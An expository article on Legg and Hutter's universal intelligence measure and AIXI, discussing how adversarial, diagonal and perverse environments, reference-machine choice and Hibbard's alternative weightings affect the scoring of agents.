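# Adversarial and perverse environments in universal intelligence tests

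## Scoring an agent across all computable environments

A universal intelligence test scores an agent (a person, an animal or a program) by how much reward it collects across a very large class of tasks. The designers of an ordinary test choose which skills count, but the purest universal test includes every task a computer could run, so nobody makes that choice. These tasks include chess, mazes and number puzzles. They also include tasks that punish sensible behaviour, reward acting at random, or exist only to make one agent fail. Researchers disagree about whether a test should count those tasks, discount them or exclude them.

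The definition behind the dispute comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They surveyed definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and distilled them into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this statement into a formula by expressing each part mathematically. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents the formula as a formal, quantitative definition of machine intelligence.

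### Agent, environment and value

The agent and the environment take turns. In each cycle, the environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent replies with an action. The reward alone defines the agent's task, which is never explained in words.

Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game of two coins. In each round, the player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads (0, 1 or 2). A correct guess wins both coins, so the reward is $1, and a wrong guess wins nothing. The player is the agent, and everything that tosses the coins and hands out the money is the environment. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and zero and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so the best policy is to always guess 1. If the coins are heavily biased towards heads, always guessing 1 is a poor policy, and an agent that keeps count of the results will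 change its guess.

Formally, an agent π is a rule that gives probabilities over the next action for every possible history of observations, rewards and actions. An environment μ is likewise a rule that gives probabilities over the next observation and reward, given the history. Neither has access to the other's inner workings, only to the history.

The value V of an agent in an environment is the total reward it can expect. An endless coin game at $1 a win would pay an unlimited total, and so would many games that an agent plays badly. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains programs by reward, usually avoids this by shrinking each reward by a fixed percentage for every cycle of delay. Legg and Hutter rejected this method because it fixes how far ahead the agent needs to look. If rewards shrink by 5 per cent per cycle, an agent will not plan much beyond 20 cycles, and whatever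 the horizon, some task needs a longer one. They instead required that the total reward from any environment never exceed 1.

The coin game meets the condition if the prize is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. An agent that always guesses 1 then has a value of 1/2, an agent that always guesses 0 has a value of 1/4, and the random agent, which picks each guess with equal probability, has a value of 1/3. When Hernández-Orallo and Dowe tried to turn the definition into a practical test in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), they pointed out that the condition favours agents that do well quickly, because most of the bounded total reward typically comes in the first few interactions.

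### Weighting by program length

To get one score, Legg and Hutter have to add up values from infinitely many environments. They cannot weight them all equally, since no uniform probability distribution exists over an infinite list. So they weight each environment by its Kolmogorov complexity, K: the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros is long but has a tiny K, because a short loop prints it. An irregular string of the same length almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. To apply K to environments, Legg and Hutter number all the computable ones and take the complexity of the number. Each extra bit halves the weight, which gives the score they call universal intelligence:

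Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward stays within 1.

Program length depends on the programming language, so the formula needs a fixed universal computer, called the reference machine. Changing the machine changes K by no more than a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two. This constant matters little for most uses of K, but it matters more for Υ because it sits in an exponent, where a shift of ten bits changes an environment's weight about a thousandfold. The effect falls on the environments that matter most to the score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that the sixteen or so environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would carry about 95 per cent of the weight.

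The choice of machine determines what those few environments look like. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a machine resembling the language Lisp would favour environments that lists describe compactly, while one resembling Prolog would favour environments built from logical rules. Legg and Hutter admitted that the ranking of agents can change with the machine. They expected the effect to be minor for very capable agents if the machine is simple, and reported that nobody had found an elegant way to choose the right machine.

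### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The formula for Υ derives from AIXI, an ideal agent Hutter had already described. AIXI begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted by 2^(−K). *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes how AIXI learns by dropping each program once the history contradicts it. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected reward under the remaining hypotheses, taking all possible futures into account.

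No agent can score higher than AIXI. Suppose an environment μ is drawn at random with probability 2^(−K(μ)), and an agent is placed in it without being told which one it is. These probabilities add up to less than 1, so in the remaining cases no environment is drawn and the agent gets zero reward. The agent's expected reward is the sum of its value in each environment times that environment's probability, which is Υ. AIXI is by definition the agent that maximizes this expected reward.

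The argument works only if AIXI and the lottery use the same reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the scorer weights environments by a different machine. AIXI's lead is also in the total score, so another agent may beat it in a particular environment. In the game with two fair coins, for example, AIXI may use some rounds to learn the game, while an agent that always guesses 1 loses no rounds to learning. Nobody can build AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because K is not computable. Legg and Hutter offered Υ as a definition and left the practical test for later.

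### The case for counting everything

Legg and Hutter wanted the class of environments to be as large as possible because they thought flexibility separates intelligence from skill. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would be useless until engineers reworked it. They limited the class to computable environments because no computer could administer the others, which have no finite description, and because most of those would contain little structure for any agent to learn. Computable environments can still involve chance, since only the probabilities have to be computable. Legg and Hutter also argued that standard physics contains no uncomputable laws.

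Another argument against removing environments because they look unfair is that the examiner would be deciding in advance which challenges count, which a definition of intelligence was supposed to leave open. The result of an IQ test depends on which problems the examiners include and how much each one counts, and those decisions reflect the examiners' culture and their theory of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, made the same complaint about rival tests for machines, some of which left researchers to devise the tasks later. They considered the choice of tasks the central problem and thought such tests had not solved it. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) restrict their proposed benchmark to games for practical reasons, but they concede that any restriction introduces a bias.

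Legg and Hutter compare defining intelligence with defining randomness. A sequence is random if it has no regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so statisticians run a battery of tests and accept that they may miss some. If they defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter argue that it is better to keep the strong definition and improve the tests. Similarly, if intelligence were defined using an approved list of environments, an engineer could build an agent for that list. They already suspected that IQ tests had this weakness, because a collection of special-purpose routines might score respectably on them and be almost useless at anything else.

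The class of computable environments also includes some in which intelligent behaviour fails, as Legg and Hutter knew. In their example, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who answers yes gets the note, and the questioner keeps it if the player answers no. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has settled on yes. But the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to that note, so a less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

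Legg and Hutter respond by pointing to the weighting. Given the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone continues with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data is Occam's razor, and Legg and Hutter regard its use as part of being intelligent. A test should therefore reward agents for using it on average, even if using it lowers their reward in some environments. The weights 2^(−K) are meant to ensure this. A program for the game with the gun will normally need extra bits to specify the exception at the thirteenth note. The game stays in the sum, but each extra bit halves its weight relative to the game without the gun.

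The case for inclusion therefore relies heavily on an appeal to Occam's razor, which not everyone accepts. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the motive for the mathematics. If simpler hypotheses are not inherently more credible, the weights are just a convention about which tasks matter, and the exponent that sets them again reflects the examiner's choice.

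Dropping the weights would not help Legg and Hutter either, because the "no free lunch" theorems in search and optimisation theory imply that no method does better than any other when averaged evenly over all possible problems. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems do not apply to Υ, since it does not average evenly. They allow that a more general theorem might limit how well any computable agent can score, which they say would suggest that their definition is too broad.

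### Four kinds of awkward environment

Four names help distinguish environments that cause trouble for Υ in different ways. The terms "hostile" and "benevolent" come from Hernández-Orallo and Dowe.

- In an indifferent environment, actions change nothing: a machine pays the same amount each cycle, whichever button the agent presses.
- In a benevolent environment, random action pays: nine buttons out of ten win a point and the tenth loses one.
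- In a hostile environment, random action loses: nine buttons out of ten lose a point and the tenth wins one.
- An adversarial environment is built to defeat a certain agent or kind of agent: a program contains a copy of one agent's code, works out what that agent would do next, and pays only for doing something else.

Indifferent environments don't change how agents rank, because they add the same amount to every agent's score, but they compress the differences between scores and waste the tester's time. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe consider one kind, environments with a constant reward, highly probable on many reference machines. Indifferent environments can also be complex. Legg and Hutter describe one with many relationships between actions and observations in which the reward is always at its maximum, so an agent that does nothing scores as well as any other.

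Benevolent and hostile environments distort the scale. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe let rewards range from −1 to 1 and call an environment "balanced" if the random agent's expected reward is exactly 0, which excludes both kinds. On Legg and Hutter's scale no reward falls below 0, so a hostile environment is one that gives the random agent almost no reward. An agent may score high in a benevolent environment without doing anything clever. Still, in both ten-button games, an agent that learns which buttons give rewards will outscore one that presses at random.

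Adversarial environments can reverse the ranking of agents. The game with the gun is a mild case, aimed at every agent that trusts a pattern after twelve rounds. Another is a guessing game in which the opponent predicts the player's next choice from earlier ones. A player with regular habits loses, while one who flips a coin breaks even. Schaul and colleagues say that the rules of an environment may include an adversary's reactions, so the definition doesn't exclude these cases. Every computable agent also has at least one environment that defeats it.

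Each of these environments has a policy that is optimal or nearly so. Leike and Hutter assume discounted rewards between 0 and 1 and finite sets of actions and percepts (a percept is an observation together with its reward). Under these assumptions, every environment in their class has an optimal policy, one that no other policy beats. Under the original condition, which only caps the total reward, an optimal policy may not exist. For example, suppose an agent can collect a reward only once, at a cycle k of its choosing, and the reward is 1 − 1/k. Waiting one more cycle always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. The agent can still get as close to 1 as it likes by waiting long enough; at cycle 1,000, for instance, it gets 0.999. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the standard term for such a policy: it is ε-optimal if, after every history,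 its value is less than ε below the best attainable value.

So an environment is perverse only in relation to a particular agent or habit. In the game with the gun, the policy "yes to every note except the thirteenth" earns $190. In the version without the gun, the same policy gives up $10 for no benefit. The program that carries a copy of one agent's code does not detect which agent is playing, and it gives full reward to any agent that reliably acts differently from the copy. A tester who removes this program for being unfair to the copied agent also removes an environment in which those other agents do perfectly.

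## An environment written to defeat one agent

Anyone who has an agent's code can write an environment that defeats it, and most of the work is copying. Take a deterministic computable agent π, meaning a program that always picks the same action after the same history. At step k the environment runs a copy of π on the history so far, compares the copy's action with the player's, and pays

r(k) = 2^(−k) if the two actions differ, and 0 if they match.

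The environment sends no observations besides the rewards. When π itself plays, it runs the same code on the same history as the environment's copy of π, so their actions always match and π earns 0. A player whose action differs from the copy's at every step earns 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1, the most that any environment in Υ can give. The name "diagonal environment" comes from Georg Cantor's proof that no list of infinite digit strings is complete. Cantor constructed a string that differs from every string on the list by changing the first digit of the first string, the second digit of the second, and so on down the diagonal.

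Suppose π has two buttons, left and right. It starts with left, repeats a press that earned a reward, and switches after one that didn't. In its diagonal environment, it alternates between left and right forever and never earns a reward. An agent that starts with right earns 1/2. The environment's copy of π would then press right again, so the agent earns 1/4 by pressing left. The copy would then press left again, so pressing right earns 1/8. The agent that collects every reward also alternates, but it starts with right instead of left.

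A programmer can repair π so that it beats this environment, which still contains the old version of π. But the repaired agent is a new program with its own diagonal environment.

More experience doesn't help either. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, asked whether any agent could learn to play optimally in every computable environment, if only on average and in the long run. They used the same construction with a reward of 1 at each step, discounted to keep the total finite. The agent's value stays at 0 after every step and the best policy's value stays at 1, so no deterministic computable agent meets even this lenient standard. They claimed no new idea for this part of their theorem and credited Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*

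### Agents that randomise

The construction fails against an agent that chooses at random, because the copy's choice need not match the player's. The environment can instead compute the agent's probabilities. At each step k, it finds the action π is least likely to take, breaking ties by a fixed order, and gives a reward of 2^(−k) only for that action. With |A| actions, the lowest probability cannot exceed 1/|A|, so π can expect at most 1/|A| of the maximum reward, which is a half with two actions and a tenth with ten. A player that always takes the action π is least likely to take still receives the maximum of 1.

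A program may only be able to estimate π's probabilities, so it can misjudge a near-tie. As Legg points out for predictors, enough simulation makes the estimate arbitrarily accurate, so the agent does at most negligibly better than the bound.

Against the random agent every step is a tie, so the environment always rewards the first action on its list. An agent that always takes that action gets the maximum reward, while the random agent's expected reward is exactly 1/|A| of the maximum. The random agent therefore fails in the sense that it never improves at one of the easiest possible tasks. Randomising still protects it to some extent, because this method can hold a deterministic agent to 0 but cannot push the random agent's expected reward below 1/|A| of the maximum.

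Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a computable agent with access to random numbers could learn to play optimally on average in every environment. An environment that rewards the action the agent is least likely to take seems to rule this out, at least for expected reward, because the gap between such an agent and the best policy never falls much below 1 − 1/|A|.

### How much weight it carries

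The diagonal environment is hardly more complex than its victim. Take the shortest program for π, which has K(π) bits, and wrap it in code that runs it, compares two actions and pays out. The wrapper has the same length, c bits, whichever agent goes inside. Therefore

K(μ) ≤ K(π) + c,

and the environment's weight in Υ is at least 2^(−K(π)−c).

If the agent and the wrapper total 100 bits, this floor is 2^(−100), or about 8 × 10^(−31). Useful programs are much longer. For an agent of one kilobyte (8,000 bits), the floor has more than 2,400 zeros after the decimal point, even without the wrapper. If diagonal environments never had more weight than this floor, a tester could ignore them.

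But the true weight may be far above the floor, because the environment needs only the actions that π takes in it when every reward is zero, not all of π. The agent with two buttons alternates between left and right, starting with left. An environment that rewards right on odd steps and left on even steps therefore never rewards that agent, and it contains no copy of any agent.

The same shortcut works against much larger programs. A chess engine millions of bits long might press the first button forever when it receives no board and no reward. An environment that rewards every button except the first would defeat it. If that environment took 10 bits to describe, its weight would be about one in a thousand. An agent can avoid defeat by such a simple environment only if its behaviour is complicated when it gets no reward.

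### AIXI and its approximations

This exact construction doesn't work against AIXI, because the environment would have to compute AIXI's next action, and no program can do that. AIXI's diagonal environment exists as a mathematical rule, but the sum includes only computable environments, so it is left out. Lattimore and Hutter note that the construction generally fails against uncomputable agents for this reason.

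An approximation of AIXI that runs on a computer is not exempt. However much time and memory it uses, it is a computable agent, so its diagonal environment is in the sum. Using a program that keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one would not avoid this, because an agent has to act at some point and so has to stop revising. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, also proved that no such program exists for AIXI itself, although one does exist for a policy within any chosen ε of optimal.

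Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, raises this objection to the method of prediction behind AIXI, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Solomonoff's predictor can learn every computable pattern only because it is not computable itself. Anyone who approximates it with a program must choose when to stop refining the approximation. If a computable rule determines that choice, the result is a computable predictor, and some computable sequence defeats it. If the choice follows no computable rule, nobody can carry out the method.

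*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that computable approximations to Solomonoff's method also lose the guarantee that predictions made with different reference machines converge in the end. Defenders of the method often rely on this convergence to say that the choice of machine hardly matters. If they turn to approximations to answer the complaint that the method is incomputable, they can no longer make that argument.

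AIXI escapes only some environments of this kind. Lattimore and Hutter describe a pair of environments that defeats deterministic agents, whether or not they are computable. In the first, "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. An agent that learns to play well there must eventually stop making long runs of "down". Let T be the step after which it never makes another. The second environment is identical up to step T, but after that a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The agent never makes that run, so its value stays at or below 1/2, while an agent that did could have at least 3/4. The environment doesn't have to compute the agent, because it only needs to contain the number T, and any whole number can be written into a program.

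An agent that explores at random can keep making long runs of "down" indefinitely. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes such an agent, Inq, which eventually plays optimally in every computable environment, provided it looks only a bounded distance ahead. Inq is not computable either.

### An adversary that a learner can beat

An environment can also work against its player in a way the player can detect and exploit. Suppose the environment counts how often the player has pressed left and right, predicts the button pressed more often (left if tied), and gives a reward only if the prediction is wrong. A player who always presses left gets no reward, but one who keeps the same count can win every round by pressing the less-used button, or right if tied.

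The table shows the share of rounds each of four players wins over a long run, first against this frequency predictor and then in the diagonal environment for the agent that stays after a win and switches after a loss.

| Player | Frequency predictor | Diagonal environment of the stay-or-switch agent |
|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 0 | 1/2 |
| Tosses a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | 2/3 | 0 |
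| Counts presses and picks the button that is behind | 1 | 1 |

The stay-or-switch agent does better against the frequency predictor than an agent that chooses by coin toss, even though it has no model of the predictor. It earns no reward in the diagonal environment written to defeat it, where even an agent that always presses left does better.

The frequency predictor is the diagonal environment for the agent that repeats whichever button it has pressed most often, starting with left. Nobody objects to it on those grounds, because nobody cares about that agent. It looks like a fair test because its rule is short, so an agent that tries simple hypotheses first should find the rule early and be rewarded for it. A tester who wants to keep it therefore can't exclude every diagonal environment. The counting player has a diagonal environment as well. It presses right, left, right, left whatever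 happens, so an environment that rewards left, right, left, right gives it nothing. Both environments are simple, and a learner could work out either of them.

An agent can learn to beat a predictor of its habits if the predictor has a fixed rule that the agent can model, but not its own diagonal environment, because that environment contains a copy of the agent being tested, and the copy already includes all of the agent's learning.

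### From prediction to action

The argument is older than Υ and was first made about prediction. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap wanted an exact formula for how strongly given evidence supports a hypothesis, which he called its "degree of confirmation". Hilary Putnam argued in *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive logic* (1963, reprinted in a 1979 collection) that no such formula could be adequate.

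In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg sets out the two conditions Putnam placed on the formula. If the objects in a series follow a computable pattern, the formula should eventually give the next case of the pattern a probability above one half, and keep doing so. The formula should also be computable, or nobody could use it as a method.

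No formula meets both conditions. A short version of the proof builds a row of objects, each either red or not red. If the formula gives the first object a probability above one half of being red, that object is not red. Otherwise it is red. The same rule applies to each later object, using its probability given the objects before it. The resulting pattern is computable, but the formula never gives its next case more than an even chance. In a radio lecture, Putnam concluded that there could be no "cleverest possible" learning machine.

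Carnap answered that some patterns were not worth learning. He would consider only laws in which each case depends on a fixed number of cases just before it. That excludes one of Putnam's examples, a row of objects in which the red ones are at the prime-numbered positions, and Carnap thought no physicist would take such a law seriously. Putnam held that existing scientific methods could establish it, so a formula meant to reconstruct those methods had to be able to establish it too. A tester who excludes awkward environments from Υ is doing the same thing as Carnap, and likewise has to explain why those cases don't matter.

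Putnam also believed that scientists avoid the problem because they don't work from a formula. They test the hypotheses that people propose and accept the first one that fits the data, so they will eventually accept the true hypothesis if anyone proposes it. Sterkenburg replies that this method does no better than Carnap's formula. No program can list all the computable patterns and nothing else, so any computable procedure for proposing hypotheses either misses some patterns or gets stuck on proposals that never yield a prediction.

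Statisticians reached a similar result through weather forecasting. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30 per cent of the days for which the forecast was 30 per cent. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), proved that a forecaster who holds consistent probabilities and updates them by Bayes's rule must be certain that they will be well calibrated in the long run. He doubted that any such forecaster would be well calibrated for every possible sequence of weather, but he didn't rule it out.

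Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no forecaster can be calibrated in every environment. He let the true chance of rain depend on the forecast, using a function whose output never equals its input. If the function turns 30 per cent into 80, it will rain on about 80 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast. The proof applies to every forecaster, computable or not, because Oakes didn't require the weather to be computable. If he had, uncomputable forecasters could have avoided defeat in the same way AIXI does.

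Dawid, commenting in the same issue, connected the note with Putnam's proof and concluded that there is "no universal algorithm" for induction. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (Belot, 2013) describes a simpler version of the adversary that uses no randomness. It snows exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below one half, so the low forecasts are always too low and the high ones always too high. Belot proves that such failures are the normal case, since every computable forecaster fails on a sequence of weather that is typical in a precise topological sense. This result has little bearing on Υ, however, because typical sequences in his sense are not computable and Υ excludes them.

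Legg added complexity to the argument a year before he and Hutter published the definition of Υ. He considered programs that predict the next bit of a sequence, and counted a program as learning the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Any predictor p gets every bit wrong on the sequence whose bits are the opposite of p's predictions. This sequence is computable, and its complexity is at most K(p) plus a constant. The same bound holds for the diagonal environment, with actions in place of predictions.

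It follows that a powerful predictor can't be simple. Suppose p learns every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits. It fails on its own diagonal sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity of more than n bits. That complexity is at most a constant more than the length of p, so p must have at least about n bits. Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits can learn all these sequences. It stores the number of programs of up to n bits that generate endless sequences, uses that count to determine how many programs to wait for, and then follows the first one whose output fits the data.

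Legg proved that, in any consistent formal system of mathematics, once n is large enough, no particular program can be proved to learn all sequences of up to n bits, even though such programs exist. He estimated the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system and reference machine. He extended both results to agents that act for reward, because choosing well requires predicting which actions will bring reward. A strong computable agent must therefore have a long program, which lowers the guaranteed weight of its diagonal environment.

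Legg found that limiting how long the sequences take to compute removes the difficulty for prediction. Suppose the test includes only sequences whose nth bit takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. One short program then learns them all. After n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next bit using the first one that agrees with the data. This predictor still has a diagonal sequence, but that sequence takes too long to compute to be in the test. Legg objected that this made the problem trivial, because the predictor could use far more time than the sequences it had to predict. If the predictor and the sequences have similar time limits, the diagonal sequence is in the test again, since computing each bit takes only as long as running the predictor and flipping its output.

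## Hibbard's measures: equally weighted environments and ranked opponents

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed two alternatives to Υ. In the first, from 2008, environments of the same size count equally, whether or not they reward sensible behaviour. In the second, from 2011, the environments are opponents that try to avoid prediction, and an agent's score depends on how much computing time they need to start beating it.

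### Sixty-four environments with equal weights

An examiner who distrusts the weights in Υ might prefer to weight every environment equally, which is possible only if the class of environments is finite. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) adapted Legg and Hutter's measure to finite machines and proved that, under one condition, equal weighting gives every agent the same score.

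A case with two buttons and two steps shows why. Each environment fixes a reward of 0 or 1 for every sequence of presses: left, right, left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right. Six rewards with two possible values give 2^6 = 64 environments, and an agent can earn at most 2 in each. One agent always presses left, and the other is the stay-or-switch agent described earlier, which starts with left and changes buttons only after a failure. Because both start with left, only the rewards for left, left-left and left-right can affect them.

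| Reward for left | Reward for left-left | Reward for left-right | Number of environments | Always-left earns | Stay-or-switch earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Each agent earns 64 in total, an average of 1 per environment. The stay-or-switch agent does better in 8 environments, worse in 8 and equally well in 48.

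Learning doesn't help because the first reward carries no information about the second. When left earns nothing, the stay-or-switch agent could be in any of 32 environments. Pressing left again earns a reward in half of them, and so does pressing right. No other rule does better or worse, so a random agent and an agent designed to fail also average 1.

### Why the proof needs states that never repeat

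Hibbard's environments are finite state machines, which have a fixed number of internal states. The current state and the agent's action determine the reward, the observation and the next state. Hibbard gave all machines with the same number of states the same weight. His condition is that a machine never returns to a state after leaving it. The 64 environments meet this condition with three states: the start, the state after the agent chooses left and the state after it chooses right.

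For any state and action, the proof pairs a machine that gives a reward of 0 for that action in that state with an otherwise identical machine that gives 1. Neither machine returns to a state, so the agent can't have seen this reward before and behaves the same way in both machines until it receives it. Across all the machines, every possible reward therefore occurs equally often at each step, and the agent's expected reward is the plain average of the possible rewards. Because this holds at every step and for machines of every size, giving more weight to early rewards or to large machines doesn't change the result.

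Without the condition, the result fails. A machine with one state always returns to it, so each button gives the same reward every time. Each reward is 0 or 1, so there are four such machines. Over two steps, the agent that always presses left earns 0, 0, 2 and 2 in them, an average of 1. The stay-or-switch agent earns 0, 1, 2 and 2, an average of 5/4. Switching after a failure helps here because left would give 0 again, while right might give 1.

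These four environments are also among the 64. If an examiner counts them twice, the stay-or-switch agent's average rises to 69/68, while the other agent's stays at 1. If the examiner instead double-counts the 8 environments that reward pressing left again after a failure, the stay-or-switch agent's average falls below the other agent's. So competence can be measured only when some reward patterns count more than others, and the choice of patterns determines which agent looks competent.

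Giving machines equal weight can give their behaviours unequal weight. Hibbard notes that the agent doesn't see a machine's states, so his model separately counts several machines that behave identically. An examiner who uses only one-state machines, all weighted equally, gives no weight to 60 of the 64 patterns of reward.

Hibbard's proof supports Legg and Hutter's reply to the no-free-lunch theorems, but it also means that the uneven weights in Υ need a justification. Legg and Hutter justified them by Occam's razor. Hibbard said that an examiner should weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past.

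Counting votes instead of averaging scores doesn't avoid the choice. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) compares pairs of agents with tools from the theory of elections. If each of the 64 environments voted for the agent that did better in it, each agent would get 8 votes and 48 environments would abstain. An ultrafilter is a rule that settles such contests by specifying which group wins for every way of dividing the voters into two groups. With finitely many voters, every ultrafilter lets a single voter decide every contest. With infinitely many environments, some ultrafilters avoid this, but someone still has to choose which one to use.

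Ten years before Hibbard's proof, Zhu and Kinzel made a stronger claim about prediction in *Anti-Predictable Sequences*. They wrote that whenever an algorithm beats chance on one sequence, it does worse than chance by the same margin on another that is no more complex. If that were exactly true, favouring simple sequences wouldn't help, since every gain would have a loss of equal weight. But the natural way to construct the second sequence is to run the predictor and reverse its successes and failures, which can add the predictor's own length to the program that generates the sequence. For example, a predictor that repeats the last bit does perfectly on 0000... and fails completely on 1010..., which needs a slightly longer program on many reference machines. Any advantage that a complexity weighting gives this predictor must come from such differences in length.

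Hibbard thought his condition described the real universe. He cited an estimate that the universe contains no more than 10^90 bits, which would make it a finite state machine. He added that the second law of thermodynamics stops it from repeating a state exactly. His result doesn't rule out learning in the real universe, because the proof averages over every possible assignment of rewards, and the universe has only one set of laws. As Hibbard says, people predict well by recognising that a situation resembles an earlier one.

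### Constraining the reference machine

Hibbard also objected to the particular weights in Υ, which depend on the reference machine. He proved that for any environment, someone can build a reference machine that makes an agent's score depend almost wholly on that environment. On this machine, the one-bit program "1" runs the chosen environment, giving it a weight of 1/2. Programs for all other environments must start with a long row of zeros, and with eleven zeros those environments have a combined weight of less than a thousandth. Every agent's score is then half its value in the chosen environment, plus less than a thousandth.

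The chosen environment could penalise AIXI. AIXI's full diagonal environment isn't computable, but Hibbard observed that an environment can store a table of AIXI's behaviour for the first n steps and give AIXI no reward during them. Some program contains this table, even though nobody can work it out. If the rewards halve at every step, as in the diagonal environments described earlier, the first ten steps account for all but a thousandth of the total reward.

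Legg and Hutter had only warned about the choice of machine. Hibbard argued that the choice had to be constrained, and proposed a machine based on an ordinary programming language. In the shorter 2009 version of his paper, he recommended a numerical language, with numbers for actions and observations. Short programs that combine arithmetic with conditions usually respond in similar ways to similar actions, so an agent can generalise from what it has tried. The physical world often behaves like this too, and Hibbard wanted the test to resemble it.

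This is more a recommendation than a formal constraint. "Ordinary" has no exact meaning, and a language designer could add a one-word command that runs a favourite environment. The proposal also abandons the goal of a test that assumes nothing about the world. Hibbard accepted this, arguing that people's idea of intelligence comes from using their minds in the physical world and that a useful measure has to abstract from that world.

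### A minimum complexity

Even a reasonable reference machine gives most of the weight in Υ to a few tiny environments. Hibbard's finite model therefore sets a lower limit L on the number of states, to stop a few small environments from dominating the score, and an upper limit H, to keep the class finite. Because the class is finite, the weights don't have to shrink towards zero, and an examiner can give larger machines more weight than smaller ones. In a revised version, Hibbard applied the limits to the length of the environment's program instead.

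Hibbard also argued that Occam's razor is grounds for preferring short programs when they are answers, whereas Υ uses programs as questions. Longer programs are harder questions, so they arguably deserve more weight. The published paper includes this argument and notes that reviewers discouraged it.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe Hibbard's proposal as counting only environments with a complexity above L. They agree that this would make the score less dependent on the reference machine, but they see no clear way to choose L. Removing the simple environments also makes it hard to test weak agents. An agent that can learn which of two buttons gives a reward, but nothing harder, may be indistinguishable from one that learns nothing. Larger environments usually take longer to give a reliable result.

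High complexity doesn't guarantee difficulty either. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give the example of an environment with two actions in which only one particular sequence of n actions leads to anything complicated. If n is 10, an agent choosing at random has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of missing that sequence and seeing only the simple part. The environment passes the minimum, but most agents would find it easy.

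A lower limit on the number of states excludes even less, because a large machine needn't use all its states. Without the ban on repeated states, one in a hundred of all machines with ten states and two actions stays in its start state whichever action the agent takes. Such a machine behaves exactly like a machine with one state. This makes the objection about weak agents less serious, but it also lets back in the simple environments that the limit was supposed to remove.

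An examiner can reduce the weight of simple environments instead of removing them. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention a scheme by the statistician Chris Wallace in which the weights shrink very slowly and still add up to 1. They also suggest giving equal weights to all environments up to some threshold and slowly falling weights beyond it. Both alternatives keep easy environments available for weak agents, though the examiner still has to choose a threshold or a rate of decline. None of these schemes separates perverse environments from others of the same size.

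### A game between a predictor and an evader

Hibbard's second response starts from a game he had introduced in 2008. In each round, a predictor and an evader choose 0 or 1 at the same time, having seen each other's earlier choices. The predictor wins if the symbols match, and the evader wins if they differ. The game is the same as "matching pennies", which *The IMP game* (2016) later used to study learning against an adversary.

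When the game is used as a test of intelligence, the predictor is the agent and the evader is the environment. The agent passes if, after some round, it never makes another mistake. Earlier mistakes don't matter, which answers Hibbard's complaint that Υ counts rewards from the first step and gives agents no time to learn. An evader can also ignore the predictor and produce a fixed sequence, so the game includes ordinary sequence prediction.

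Hibbard proved in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* that a player with enough computing time wins this game. If the evader is known to stay within some time limit that grows with the number of rounds, the predictor can use Legg's method for sequences with a time limit, which goes through a growing list of programs and copies the first one that fits the data. The only change is that the predictor also gives each program the history of predictions, because the evader may react to them. The list eventually includes the evader's actual program. Once the predictor starts copying a wrong program ahead of it, either that program's output matches the evader's in every later round, or the predictor makes one mistake and discards the program. The predictor therefore makes only finitely many mistakes.

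Flipping the output of the predictor's program turns it into an evader that eventually escapes every predictor that runs within the time limit. Whichever side has enough time to simulate all possible opponents wins. An opponent that chooses truly at random still wins half the rounds, but a program that only imitates randomness loses to an opponent with enough computing time.

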